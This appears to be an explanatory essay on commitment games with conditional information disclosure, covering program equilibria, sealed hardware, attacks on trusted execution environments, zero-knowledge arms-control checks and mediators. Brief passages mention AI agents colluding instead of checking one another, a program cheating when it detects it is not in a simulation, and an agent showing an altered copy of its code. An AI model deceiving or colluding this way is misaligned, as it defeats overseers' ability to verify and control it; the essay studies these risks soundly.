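Conditional promises can be circular. Suppose two retailers each advertise a product for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) uses this example to introduce a simple remedy. Each player chooses a commitment device, which is anything that selects the player's action for them, and the device must respond to the other player's device rather than to the action that device selects. If each retailer advertises that it will undercut the price printed in the other's advertisement, both sell for $450, without contradiction.

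The second example is a divorce in which each spouse does better by being aggressive, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a cooperative settlement. Each may hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer and is otherwise aggressive. If both hire flexible lawyers, they get the cooperative settlement, and neither gains by switching, because the other side's lawyer would then turn aggressive.

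Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a rich enough set of devices, two players with no private information can reach any feasible outcome that gives each of them at least a certain floor, which is the most a player could get if the other did everything possible to hold them down. Such a result is called a folk theorem. Folk theorems were already known for games that players repeat many times, where fear of future retaliation keeps players to an outcome, as the devices do here in a single round. The devices are also voluntary, because any player may play the original game without committing to anything.

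Some outcomes require a lottery. Suppose two players dispute a prize. Each gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. To get 5 each on average, they must choose at random who gives way, but they might not trust each other to make the draw. Kalai and colleagues have each player submit a number between 0 and 1. The players' commitment devices add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If one player picks a number at random, the result is random whatever the other picks, so neither can rig the draw.

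Celik and Peters's *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* traces this line of work back to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model of computer programs that read each other. The work later extended to commitments between agents with private information.

### Commitment without proof

The choice of a device can itself convey information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is buried in one of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. One person lives at the first place and another at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own place. They cannot talk. Without devices, they can meet at the treasure at most two thirds of the time. With devices, a person who knows the treasure is at home chooses a "stubborn" device that stays there, and otherwise chooses a "flexible" one. A flexible device goes to meet a stubborn one, and two flexible devices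 meet at the third place, so the two people always find the treasure.

This works because both people want the same thing. When their interests conflict, a player can choose whichever device a more favoured type would have chosen. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, showed that when players have private information, the equilibrium payoffs conditional commitments can achieve are those that are feasible, incentive compatible and interim individually rational. The last condition is the same floor as before, but calculated for a player who knows their own type and not the others'.

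Commitment therefore prevents broken promises but not lying. In the sale, either trader can refuse to trade, so each must expect a payoff of at least zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out an efficient, incentive-compatible procedure that meets this condition. In the territory dispute, state 1 could commit to giving a strong opponent more than a weak one, but a weak state 2 would submit the same device as a strong one.

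### Devices that also disclose

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, the published version of their 2022 paper, add proof to these devices. After learning its type, each agent submits a device with two parts:

- A response rule selects the agent's action, given the other agents' devices and a shared random signal such as a coin toss.
- A disclosure rule decides, separately for each other agent, whether to prove the agent's type to it or show it nothing. This decision also depends on the other agents' devices.

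The agents first need a plan, which assigns actions to every possible combination of types. In the sale, the plan was to trade at the midpoint whenever v is above c. In the equilibrium that DiGiovanni and Clifton construct, every agent submits a device that uses the same plan. The device proves its agent's type to every agent with a matching device and reveals nothing to the others. If all the devices match, each carries out its agent's part of the plan. If one does not, the others punish the agent that submitted it. Every type submits the same device, so the choice of device reveals nothing about an agent's type.

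The punishment sets the floor. Let tⱼ be agent j's type, let t₋ⱼ be the types of the others, and let xⱼ(tⱼ) be what j expects under the plan. The plan is interim individually rational if the others have some punishment τ, which may depend on their own types, such that for every type tⱼ

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ maxₐ E[uⱼ(t, a, τ(t₋ⱼ))].

The right-hand side is the payoff from j's best action a against the punishment, averaged over the others' types because j doesn't know them. The same punishment has to work against every type of j, since the others may not know which type they are punishing.

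The theorem is that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible and interim individually rational. The proof has two halves.

The first half shows that any plan meeting the floor can be an equilibrium. If everyone submits the recommended device, all the devices match, so the agents learn each other's types and can follow a plan that depends on them. If one agent submits something else, the remaining devices still match one another, so their owners share their types and can coordinate the punishment. The deviating agent learns nothing and has to pick its best action against the punishment while still guessing at the others' types. The floor is defined as its payoff in this situation. Since the plan gives it at least that much, it has no reason to deviate.

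The second half shows that no equilibrium can leave an agent below its floor. An agent can always choose a device that commits it to nothing. If its equilibrium payoff is below the floor, then however the other devices respond to this choice, at least one type of the agent has an action that gives it a higher payoff than the equilibrium does. That type would deviate, so the outcome can't be an equilibrium.

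Forges required a second inequality. If μ is the plan, an agent of type tⱼ must also expect at least as much from the truth as from having the others treat it as some other type sⱼ:

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ E[uⱼ(t, μ(sⱼ, t₋ⱼ))].

DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition because no device can prove a false type. An agent may still want the others to believe it is a different type, but it cannot make them believe this. A device that withholds the proof does not match and is punished. Each type therefore chooses only between the plan and the punishment, which the first inequality already covers. In the sale, the midpoint rule gives every trader at least zero, so it is now an equilibrium, and it is efficient.

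The punishment may depend as much on the agents' secrecy as on their threats. In 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes proposed devices that also prove their owners' types and punish anyone who does not do the same. But those devices disclose unconditionally, so an agent could refuse to cooperate, learn the others' types anyway and use them to soften or escape the punishment. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton, this leaves a smaller set of possible payoffs than even Forges's devices allow.

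DiGiovanni and Clifton say the equilibrium payoffs include all ex post efficient ones. That is slightly too broad, because some efficient outcomes leave a type below its floor. For example, an agreement that gave a strong state 2 none of the territory would waste nothing, but the strong state would rather fight. However, an efficient outcome that meets every floor is normally available. Every type gets at least its floor in any equilibrium of the original game. If some combination of types leads to a wasteful outcome there, the agents can replace it, for that combination alone, with one that is better for some of them and worse for none. No type expects less than before, so every type still gets at least its floor. The theorem also allows the wasteful equilibrium, so it shows that agents could reach an efficient outcome but doesn't predict that they will.

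### The state with a weak point

Conditional disclosure solves the problem of state 2, which could not admit inspectors because they would also find its vulnerable site. State 2 discloses everything, but only if state 1 has committed to offer it a share equal to its chance of winning and not to attack the site. State 2 commits to accept the offer.

A strong state 2 then gets 0.7 and a weak one gets 0.3. State 1 believes its opponent is strong with probability 0.6, so it expects to keep 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46.

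| | Without an agreement | With conditional disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong state 2 | Fights and expects 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Weak state 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| State 1, on average | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The agreement saves the 0.12 of the territory's value that war had been destroying on average. State 1 gains 0.02 and state 2 gains 0.10.

The agreement also meets both states' floors. If state 1 refuses to commit, state 2 can keep the inspectors out and reject every offer. State 1 then expects 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36 from war, net of its cost of 0.1. If state 2 refuses, state 1 can offer it nothing, and state 2's best response is to fight, which gives it 0.2 if it is weak or 0.6 if it is strong. State 1 would have reason to sign even without the threat of certain war, because the agreement gives it more than the 0.44 it averages in the original game.

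A weak state 2 would get 0.7 instead of 0.3 if it passed for a strong one, so these terms are not incentive compatible, and Forges's devices could not support them. Here the inspectors' report keeps a weak state 2 from passing for a strong one, because state 2 gets 0.3 if it proves it is weak and no agreement if it proves nothing.

The two sides could also settle on other terms. Both prefer a peaceful settlement to war if a strong state 2 gets between 0.6 and 0.8 and a weak one between 0.2 and 0.4. If state 1 could dictate the agreement, it might offer shares of 0.61 and 0.21 and keep 0.55 on average. Under the original terms, state 1 offers state 2 a share equal to its chance of winning. With these costs of war, state 1 makes its small gain from those terms only if it thinks state 2 is more likely to be strong than weak. Otherwise it prefers to make a low offer and risk war, and it would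 commit voluntarily only if state 2 accepted a smaller share.

### The contest

In the contest where the firm that spends more wins the prize, each firm was worse off if it alone disclosed its value. Kovenock and colleagues considered a pact under which each firm discloses only if the other does, which is a form of conditional disclosure. But the pact left expected profits unchanged, because the firms could still spend as they liked.

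Once both values are known, competition leaves the lower-value firm with no profit and the higher-value firm with only the difference between the two values. A firm with a value of 0.6 has the higher value 60% of the time, and the difference then averages 0.3, so its expected profit is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the same as without the pact.

DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore tie disclosure to what the firms spend. Both firms prove their values and commit to a rule under which the firm with the higher value spends a tiny amount and the other spends nothing. A firm with value s has the higher value with probability s, so its expected payoff is almost s × s = s², about twice the s²/2 it expected before. The firm with the lower value also gains, because it no longer spends money on a contest it loses.

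The rule works only if firms must prove the values they disclose. A firm with a value of 0.3 expects a payoff of about 0.09 under the rule, but if it could falsely claim a value of 1, it would win nearly every time and expect about 0.3.

The firms could also agree to spend nothing and let a coin toss decide the winner, which needs no disclosure. The table compares a firm's expected profit under each arrangement.

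| Value of the prize to the firm | No agreement | Both disclose, spending is free | Both disclose, winner spends almost nothing | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The disclosure agreement always gives the prize to the firm that values it more, so the two firms' profits add up to almost 2/3 on average, compared with 1/2 for the coin toss. But firms with values below 0.5 do better with the coin toss. Firms that already know their values may therefore disagree about which agreement to sign.

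DiGiovanni and Clifton call the disclosure agreement only nearly efficient because the winner always has to spend something. If neither firm spent anything, they would be tied, and the original rules would award the prize at random. Half of any positive amount the winner spends would also be enough, so the winner always spends more than necessary.

"Efficient" here means efficient for the two firms only. An agreement to spend almost nothing in a competition for a public contract is collusion, and it may hurt the public. Kovenock and colleagues similarly argue that banning the milder pact to share information would help outsiders and leave the firms no worse off if the spending the pact prevents would have benefited others, as research often does.

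### When conditions are unnecessary

Conditional disclosure is demanding for agents, so it is useful to know when something simpler is enough. DiGiovanni and Clifton compare four cases, which differ in whether disclosure can be conditional and whether an agent can prove part of its type without proving all of it. In every case the agents have commitment devices, and the payoffs must be feasible and meet the floors. The table lists what else is needed to reach a given set of payoffs in equilibrium.

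| | Agents can prove all or nothing | Agents can also prove part |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure can be conditional | Nothing else | Nothing else |
| Disclosure is only unconditional | Full unraveling, or incentive compatibility | Full unraveling, or incentive compatibility for whatever stays hidden |

The top row is the theorem. Partial proof adds nothing there, because an agent can safely show everything to others that have bound themselves.

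The bottom left-hand case fits the state with a weak point if it cannot make disclosure conditional. Unraveling fails because a strong state 2 loses 0.1 by admitting inspectors. With the numbers used here, an agreement that is incentive compatible without any proof can still be efficient, so DiGiovanni and Clifton's claim that the example requires conditional disclosure for efficiency is too strong. If state 2 binds itself to accept 0.62 of the territory and to reject anything less, whatever its type, neither type has anything to lie about. State 1 would keep 0.38, more than the 0.36 it expects from certain war, so it gives in and there is peace.

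This flat split gives state 1 less than the 0.44 it averages in the original game, so state 1 agrees only under threat, whereas conditional disclosure made everyone better off. The split also stops working when state 1 is more confident. If state 1 thought the chance of a strong opponent was only 0.3, it would expect 0.48 from war, and no flat split could give it that much and still satisfy a strong state 2. Guaranteeing peace would then require some form of disclosure.

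The bottom right-hand case applies if inspectors can measure state 2's strength without finding the weak point, which does not affect the settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this by applying Forges's theorem to whatever remains hidden after unraveling. Partial, unconditional disclosure is enough when it reveals the private information that the agreement depends on.

This depends on unraveling happening. In the simpler territory dispute, a strong state 2 was indifferent between proving its strength and going to war unless state 1 committed to offering slightly more than 0.6, so a state can benefit from making disclosure conditional even if it has nothing to fear from inspectors.

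Partial proof can also fail when the same facts determine both what a sender wants to prove and what it wants to hide. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a village along two sides of a square mountain, whose warriors camp somewhere on the slopes. The further the camp is from the nearer of the two sides, the higher and tougher the warriors are, so the camp's position determines their strength. In a war, the enemy will drop paratroopers as close to the camp as it can, and the village wants them to land as far from its houses as possible.

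Each side of the mountain has length 1. A village that reveals a camp high on the mountain proves its strength and draws the paratroopers away from the houses, so it willingly discloses. A village with a low camp would draw them closer by revealing it. When all the villages whose camps are less than about 0.38 from the nearer side stay silent, the average position of their camps is about 0.38 from both sides, and the paratroopers aim for that point. None of the silent villages can move the landing further from the houses by revealing its camp, so unraveling stops.

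The enemy still doesn't know how strong a silent village is. A settlement that gave stronger villages more would tempt weaker ones to exaggerate their undisclosed strength, so it would not be incentive compatible. If disclosure were conditional on an agreement, the village could reveal its camp after the enemy had committed to settle. DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open the general question of when partial unraveling reveals enough to make an efficient agreement incentive compatible.

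## How conditional disclosure could be carried out

The theorem about conditional disclosure assumes devices that recognise one another, prove their owners' types and carry out an agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton call this an idealised standard, and wrote in 2023 that no existing institution or AI system met it. In any practical version, the sender must be confident that the receiver cannot use the information outside the agreement, and the receiver must be confident that the information is genuine. Researchers have proposed providing these assurances with sealed hardware, cryptographic proofs and programs that read each other. People already use mediators and confidentiality agreements for similar purposes.

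### Programs that read each other

The simplest case involves no private information. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz let the players submit computer programs that could read each other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else, both get 3. A player who submits a program that behaves differently gets at most 1.

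This solution is fragile, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If two people write the program independently and name a variable differently, the programs defect against each other. The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem have the same weakness, because they cooperate only with the exact devices they were designed for.

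Programs can instead look for a proof about each other's behaviour. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a program that defects unless it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit this program, because whatever it proves is true. Earlier work showed that two copies cooperate if the maximum length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. Duclaux and colleagues checked the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They also studied programs that see only part of each other, and found in experiments that seeing more made more cooperation possible. They regard this as a possible danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check one another could collude instead.

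Cooper and colleagues doubt that proofs will work for large neural networks, because it may be impossible to prove anything about their behaviour. Simulation avoids this problem, since a program can run another without a proof of what it will do. In a 2019 design by Caspar Oesterheld, a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two copies of this program meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and all the earlier ones then cooperate too. With ε = 0.01, this takes 100 runs on average. A player who always defects against this program gets 5 one time in a hundred and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.04, which is still worse than cooperating.

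With three players, if each program cooperates outright with probability 0.01 and otherwise simulates the other two, each run starts almost two more on average, so the process has only about a 1% chance of ever finishing. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared sequence of random numbers that limits the depth of every simulation. Their programs also look back over several rounds of simulated play to determine whom to punish, because if player 2 defects in a simulation, it may only be punishing player 3. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve everything that exact matching can.

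### A program that discloses conditionally

DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's design to private information. Each program can now be queried for the action it would take and for whether it would disclose its owner's type. A shared source supplies a random number between 0 and 1 for each level of simulation. A program can read the numbers for its own level and the next one, but it cannot detect which level it is on. If it could detect that it was in a simulation, it could cooperate there and cheat in the real game.

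Take the buyer and seller who have agreed to trade at the midpoint of their two values whenever the buyer's is higher. Let ε be 0.01, and suppose the random numbers for the first four levels are 0.62, 0.35, 0.004 and 0.007. The seller's program then runs as follows:

1. Before it trades on the agreed terms, it runs the buyer's program to see whether that program would disclose the buyer's value.
2. At this second level, the buyer's program runs the seller's program to see whether it would disclose the seller's value and keep to the terms.
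3. The third number is below 0.01, so at the third level the seller's program discloses without checking anything. It also keeps to the terms, because the fourth number is below 0.01 too, which means that the buyer's program would disclose at the next level without checking.
4. The buyer's program at the second level therefore discloses.
5. The seller's program runs the buyer's program again to see whether it would keep to the terms. It would, because the seller's program discloses at the third level.
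6. The seller's program trades on the agreed terms.

The buyer's program follows the same steps with the roles reversed. A single small number would not have stopped the simulations, because the terms depend on both values. A program can disclose its owner's value without checking anything, but it cannot apply the terms until the other program has disclosed too.

If the buyer's program refuses to disclose, the seller's program refuses to trade. It also refuses if the buyer's program discloses but would break the terms. A cheating program can escape punishment only if one of the first two random numbers is below ε, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)², or about 2%. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that no player can gain more on average by switching programs than

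u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where u is the highest payoff in the game. With u = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.02.

A smaller ε reduces the temptation to cheat, but the programs take longer to stop because two small numbers in a row appear only after about 1/ε² levels.

| ε | Upper limit on the gain from switching, if u = 1 | Average levels of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | about 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | about 10,000 |
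| 0.001 | 0.002 | about 1,000,000 |

Each run can also start two more, so a computer that carried out every run separately would never finish in practice. To finish, a computer would have to store and reuse results. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove only that the process ends eventually.

The small chance of escaping punishment is often not enough to make cheating worthwhile. In the dispute over the state with a weak point, state 1 expects 0.46 from the agreement. If it cheated, it would usually get no more than the 0.36 it expects from certain war. Even with a 2% chance of taking everything, it would average only about 0.37. The chance matters more for an agent that gains little from the agreement, such as a buyer who values the object at almost nothing.

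### Is this the program that will run?

Reading a program shows what it would do if it ran, but an agent could show one program and run another. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem but do not solve it. An AI agent could hand over an altered copy of itself, or hand over a true copy while other copies elsewhere remained free to act.

An agent that shares its real code may also reveal its private information before the other side has disclosed anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code that governs an agent's strategy separate from the code that holds its private information, so that the agent can share its strategy without revealing that information.

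Another proposal is for AI agents to place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code, but they cannot act outside the box. They work out what each agent's commitments require and report only the resulting actions and disclosures to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that another agent's device has refused to disclose, the box deletes everything inside it. The box does not act as a mediator, because the agents and their copies make all the decisions. But the agents still have to trust the box, and they need some assurance that the copies are genuine and that the originals will do what the copies report.

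The agents also have to understand the code they read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Models were less accurate when a program's behaviour was partly random. In a separate test, agents wrote programs to play against each other, and those told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents.

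Newer models should be better at reading such programs, but these were short scripts written by people. An agent whose commitments are spread across the parameters of a neural network may have no readable rule. DiGiovanni and Clifton worry that agents trained by different developers may not understand each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs, which avoids the need for a formal proof but allows mistakes.

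### Selling an idea inside sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs a program sealed off from everyone, including the machine's owner. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that cloud customers use such hardware to hide their data from the cloud company.

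Stephenson and colleagues, two of whom work at the investment firm Pantera Capital, propose using this hardware to sell ideas that an inventor could not otherwise reveal safely. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into the hardware, and the investor gives its agent a budget. The inventor's agent explains the idea, and the agents negotiate a price. If both accept it, the hardware releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either agent withdraws, the hardware deletes the whole session.

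Let ω be what the idea is worth with the investor's help, and let α₀ be the share of that value the inventor could get alone. The agents split the gain from the deal equally, so the price is

P = α₀ω + (1 − α₀)ω/2 = (1 + α₀)ω/2.

For the earlier idea, which was worth $800,000 with the investor and $400,000 without, α₀ is one half and the price is $600,000. If the inventor could earn only $80,000 alone, the price would fall to $440,000 and each side would gain $360,000 instead of $200,000.

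The agents may make mistakes. If the investor's agent offers too little, the inventor's agent refuses, so an investor's agent that is as likely to offer too little as too much loses half of all deals. The budget limits overpayment. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $1 million, and inventors should receive 60% of the value. Without a budget, the investor would lose money on average if its agent's errors ranged beyond $400,000 in either direction. With a budget of $600,000, the right price for the best idea, the investor could tolerate errors of up to $600,000.

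Stephenson and colleagues recognise that sealed hardware can fail, so they suggest splitting the secret among several providers in such a way that k of them must collude to read it. Suppose there is a probability p of detecting each provider's breach, independently of the others. The chance of detecting at least one is then 1 − (1 − p)^k. Each colluder gains ω/k if the breach goes undetected and pays a penalty C otherwise, so collusion does not pay when

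(1 − p)^k × ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)^k] × C.

The most valuable secret that this arrangement can protect is therefore

kC[1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

(The paper also gives the detection chance as p^k in one place, which would make larger conspiracies harder to detect and does not lead to its final formula.)

Stephenson and colleagues estimate that a detected breach would cost a large provider about $7.5 billion. If three providers must collude and each breach has a 0.5% chance of being detected, an inventor could safely disclose an idea worth up to about $340 million. They raise this limit to about $1 billion by assuming that larger conspiracies are much easier to detect. An inventor with a more valuable idea could disclose only part of it.

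The limit applies to the total value of everything that a single breach would expose. If the same providers held a thousand secrets worth $1 million each and one breach revealed them all, the total would be $1 billion, which exceeds the $340 million limit even though each secret is far below it. The calculation also assumes that the attackers are providers with a business to lose.

### Forgetting instead of promising

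Schlegel and Sun study deletion more generally, as a way for an agent to commit to forgetting what it has learned. They imagine a pill that removes chosen memories and lets others see that the person has taken it. An AI agent could forget just as credibly if sealed hardware held the only copy of its memory.

In one example, a pharmacist offers the same customer one item a day for two days. The item is worth the same to the customer on both days, and this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the pharmacist remembers whether the customer bought on the first day, the price starts at 0.3 and doubles on the second day if they did. Customers with values between 0.3 and 0.6 wait until the second day, because buying at once would make them look willing to pay more. The pharmacist then earns 0.45 on average over the two days.

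A pharmacist who will forget the first day charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5. Forgetting makes disclosure safe here without any promise about future prices, so customers have no reason to hide their values. But their expected gain falls from about 0.33 to 0.25.

Schlegel and Sun also suggest that two governments could avoid a war by letting generals inspect each other's bases, negotiate a settlement and then forget what they saw. This would protect the state with a weak point, because state 1 would again have to guess which site was vulnerable. Forgetting can replace a promise not to misuse information, but the states would still need some way to enforce the agreed division of territory.

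### Breaking the seal

Recent attacks show that a machine's owner can sometimes read what is inside its sealed hardware or fake the attestation. In late 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, which Schneier says defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The attacker must control the operating system and spend about three minutes inserting a small device between a memory chip and its slot. The cybersecurity news site SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

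The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a device costing less than $200 that makes memory discard updates. The processor then reads old data as if it were current. Programs usually delete a secret by overwriting it, so an attacker who blocked the overwriting might preserve the secret. The researchers also changed the record that shows which software a machine started with, so that a machine under their control could pass as a trusted one.

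Other attacks need no device between the processor and its memory. In November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich published Mior, which XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls a software-only attack. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), Mior let the researchers read and change protected memory in all 1,000 attempts and make a malicious program's attestation describe a harmless one. The attacker must control the software that manages the server, the firmware that starts it and a device such as a graphics card. AMD has listed a firmware fix and planned to send server makers a further update in December.

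Updates help only if the other side can tell that a machine has them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that, on one generation of AMD processors, attackers who can run their own code on old firmware can extract the secret the chip uses to derive its signing keys. They could then make an outdated machine appear up to date.

Even a genuine attestation may come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research on an attack in which a user checks a legitimate server but sends data to a compromised one. The attestation shows which software is running but not on which machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

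*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that a trusted organisation vouch for the machines it manages, and assumes that attackers cannot physically reach them. Stephenson and colleagues likewise recommend evidence that a machine is in a cloud provider's data centre. An inventor should therefore not negotiate on a server that the investor owns, and two rival governments would need a host that both trust. The host would have to keep both sides from physically reaching the machine, but it would not have to see the secret or make any decisions.

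### Do AI agents disclose more when the hardware is sealed?

Even perfect hardware would be of little use if the agents inside withheld information anyway. A language model cannot observe what machine it is running on, so it has to rely on evidence in its input. Enrico Bottazzi and Pia Park tested how models respond to such evidence in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, published in March 2026. Ten models each acted as an inventor's agent and answered questions from an investor's agent. The researchers ran each model five times on every combination of ten inventions and four kinds of evidence, for 2,000 runs in total. One of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored every answer from 0 (no disclosure) to 1 (full disclosure).

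| Evidence given to the inventor's agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No claim that the hardware is sealed | 0.30 |
| A claim that it is sealed | 0.45 |
| The claim and a passing attestation | 0.47 |
| The claim and a failing attestation | 0.09 |

The researchers simulated the TEE rather than running the models in one, and they supplied the attestation result themselves. Bottazzi and Park note that real sealed hardware would have hidden the answers they needed to score.

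An unsupported claim raised disclosure much more than a passing attestation did. Security requires the opposite, since a dishonest investor can make the claim but should not be able to produce the attestation. A passing attestation had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Disclosure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while disclosure by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by about 71%. A failing attestation made all ten models disclose less, by between 40% and 99%.

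According to the theory of Stephenson and colleagues, an inventor's agent in secure hardware should disclose everything, but the models in their experiment disclosed less than half on average. The experiment doesn't show whether the models doubted the hardware or withheld information for some other reason, such as a general habit of protecting secrets. Bottazzi and Park had earlier found that models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under the same kind of protection.

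### Proving one fact and nothing else

A sender that could prove only the fact that matters to the agreement would not need to hide its secret in a box. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If the state with a weak point could prove its strength this way, it could disclose it unconditionally, because state 1 would not learn where to attack.

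Stephenson and colleagues see two difficulties with selling ideas in this way. First, the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. In their example, a buyer looking for a forklift gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds while using little fuel, but then discovers it has bought an elephant. Second, the proven fact may be valuable in itself. During the Second World War, other programmes could have worked out which approaches to pursue just from learning that a rival had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction.

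Other cryptographic methods let the buyer examine more. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold part of the secret and work out an answer together, so none of them sees the whole. If too many of them collude, they can reconstruct the secret. Obfuscation could in principle hide the workings of a program that anyone can run, but Stephenson and colleagues consider it still mostly theoretical.

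A mathematical proof about data does not show that the data are true. A government could prove that a list of its forces implies a certain strength, but the list might be false. In arms control, inspectors therefore need to measure the weapons themselves without learning how they work.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way for inspectors to check that a nuclear warhead due for dismantling is real without its owner revealing the design. The method compares the warhead with another that both sides accept as genuine, by sending neutrons through each into a set of detectors.

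Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with the difference between an agreed total and the count a genuine warhead should produce. If the agreed total is 1,000 and 300 neutrons should reach a certain detector, the owner loads 700. With a genuine warhead, every detector shows about 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. If someone has removed material and 450 neutrons reach that detector instead, it shows 1,150.

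The owner might try to cheat by loading only 550 into the detector meant for a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use for which warhead. If the owner has adjusted one set to suit the fake, the inspectors have an even chance of using it on the genuine warhead and noticing the mismatch. After five independent rounds, the chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32.

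Glaser, Goldston and other researchers demonstrated the comparison in 2016 using arrangements of metal cubes. In 2018, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a related method that can distinguish isotopes. Both experiments used stand-ins for warheads. The comparison shows only that two objects match, so inspectors need a genuine warhead to compare against. They might get one by taking it from a randomly chosen missile already in service.

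### Mediators and confidentiality agreements

The older alternatives rely on people to keep secrets. For each method, the table shows what the receiver knows after negotiations fail and what the two sides have to trust.

| Method | What the receiver knows if there is no deal | What the two sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that read each other | Whatever the code revealed | That the code shown is the code in use |
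| Sealed hardware | That the agents did not agree | The chip and whoever houses it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proven fact | That the data or object is genuine |
| Human mediator | Whatever the mediator passed on | The mediator's honesty and discretion |
| Confidentiality agreement | Everything the sender showed | The courts and the sender's ability to detect misuse |

A mediator can hear both sides' secrets and propose terms without repeating what either has said. Unlike a program, an experienced mediator can also judge unusual evidence and ask unplanned questions. But mediators cannot forget what they hear, and they may use it for their own gain. Schlegel and Sun cite research on auctioneers who face this temptation. Suppose the winner of an auction pays the second-highest bid, and the sealed bids are $100 and $70. The auctioneer could invent a bid of $95 and make the winner pay $25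 more.

Mediators and lawyers also charge for their services, and contracts need courts to enforce them. A spy selling names to the KGB has no court to enforce the deal. Schlegel and Sun's solution still uses a trusted intermediary to hold the money while the buyer checks the names, and a pill that makes the buyer forget them if there is no sale.

A confidentiality agreement can be enforced only after someone breaks it, whereas sealed hardware is meant to prevent misuse. Stephenson and colleagues add that strict enforcement can punish innocent people. An investor who rejects an idea and later funds a similar one may have copied it or heard about it from someone else. Sealed hardware avoids this dispute if the investor never learns the rejected idea.

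After a sale, however, the investor has the idea and could pass it on, and the inventor could sell it again. Schlegel and Sun would have the seller forget the idea too, but an inventor who keeps working in the same field can hardly do that. Stephenson and colleagues expect hardware to replace some legal agreements and be used alongside others, and they suggest clearer rules about who is liable when a secret leaks.

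## Why agents may still refuse a conditional deal

Clifton and colleagues argued that two agents who can prove what they know and bind themselves to any agreement always have an efficient equilibrium available, so agents who fail to disclose conditionally must lack at least one of these abilities. Whether this conclusion follows depends on how the agents choose among equilibria.

### When the claim holds

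The claim is strongest for agents who always settle on an efficient equilibrium when one exists. If such agents could disclose and commit, then by the theorem an efficient equilibrium would exist, and they would play it. So if they fought an avoidable war, they must have been unable to disclose or unable to commit. The assumption that agents settle on efficient equilibria is fairly reasonable, since agents who can see that an outcome hurts them all have a reason to look for a better one. Clifton and colleagues attribute this assumption to Fearon, and they think rational agents would be unlikely to settle on a wasteful equilibrium.

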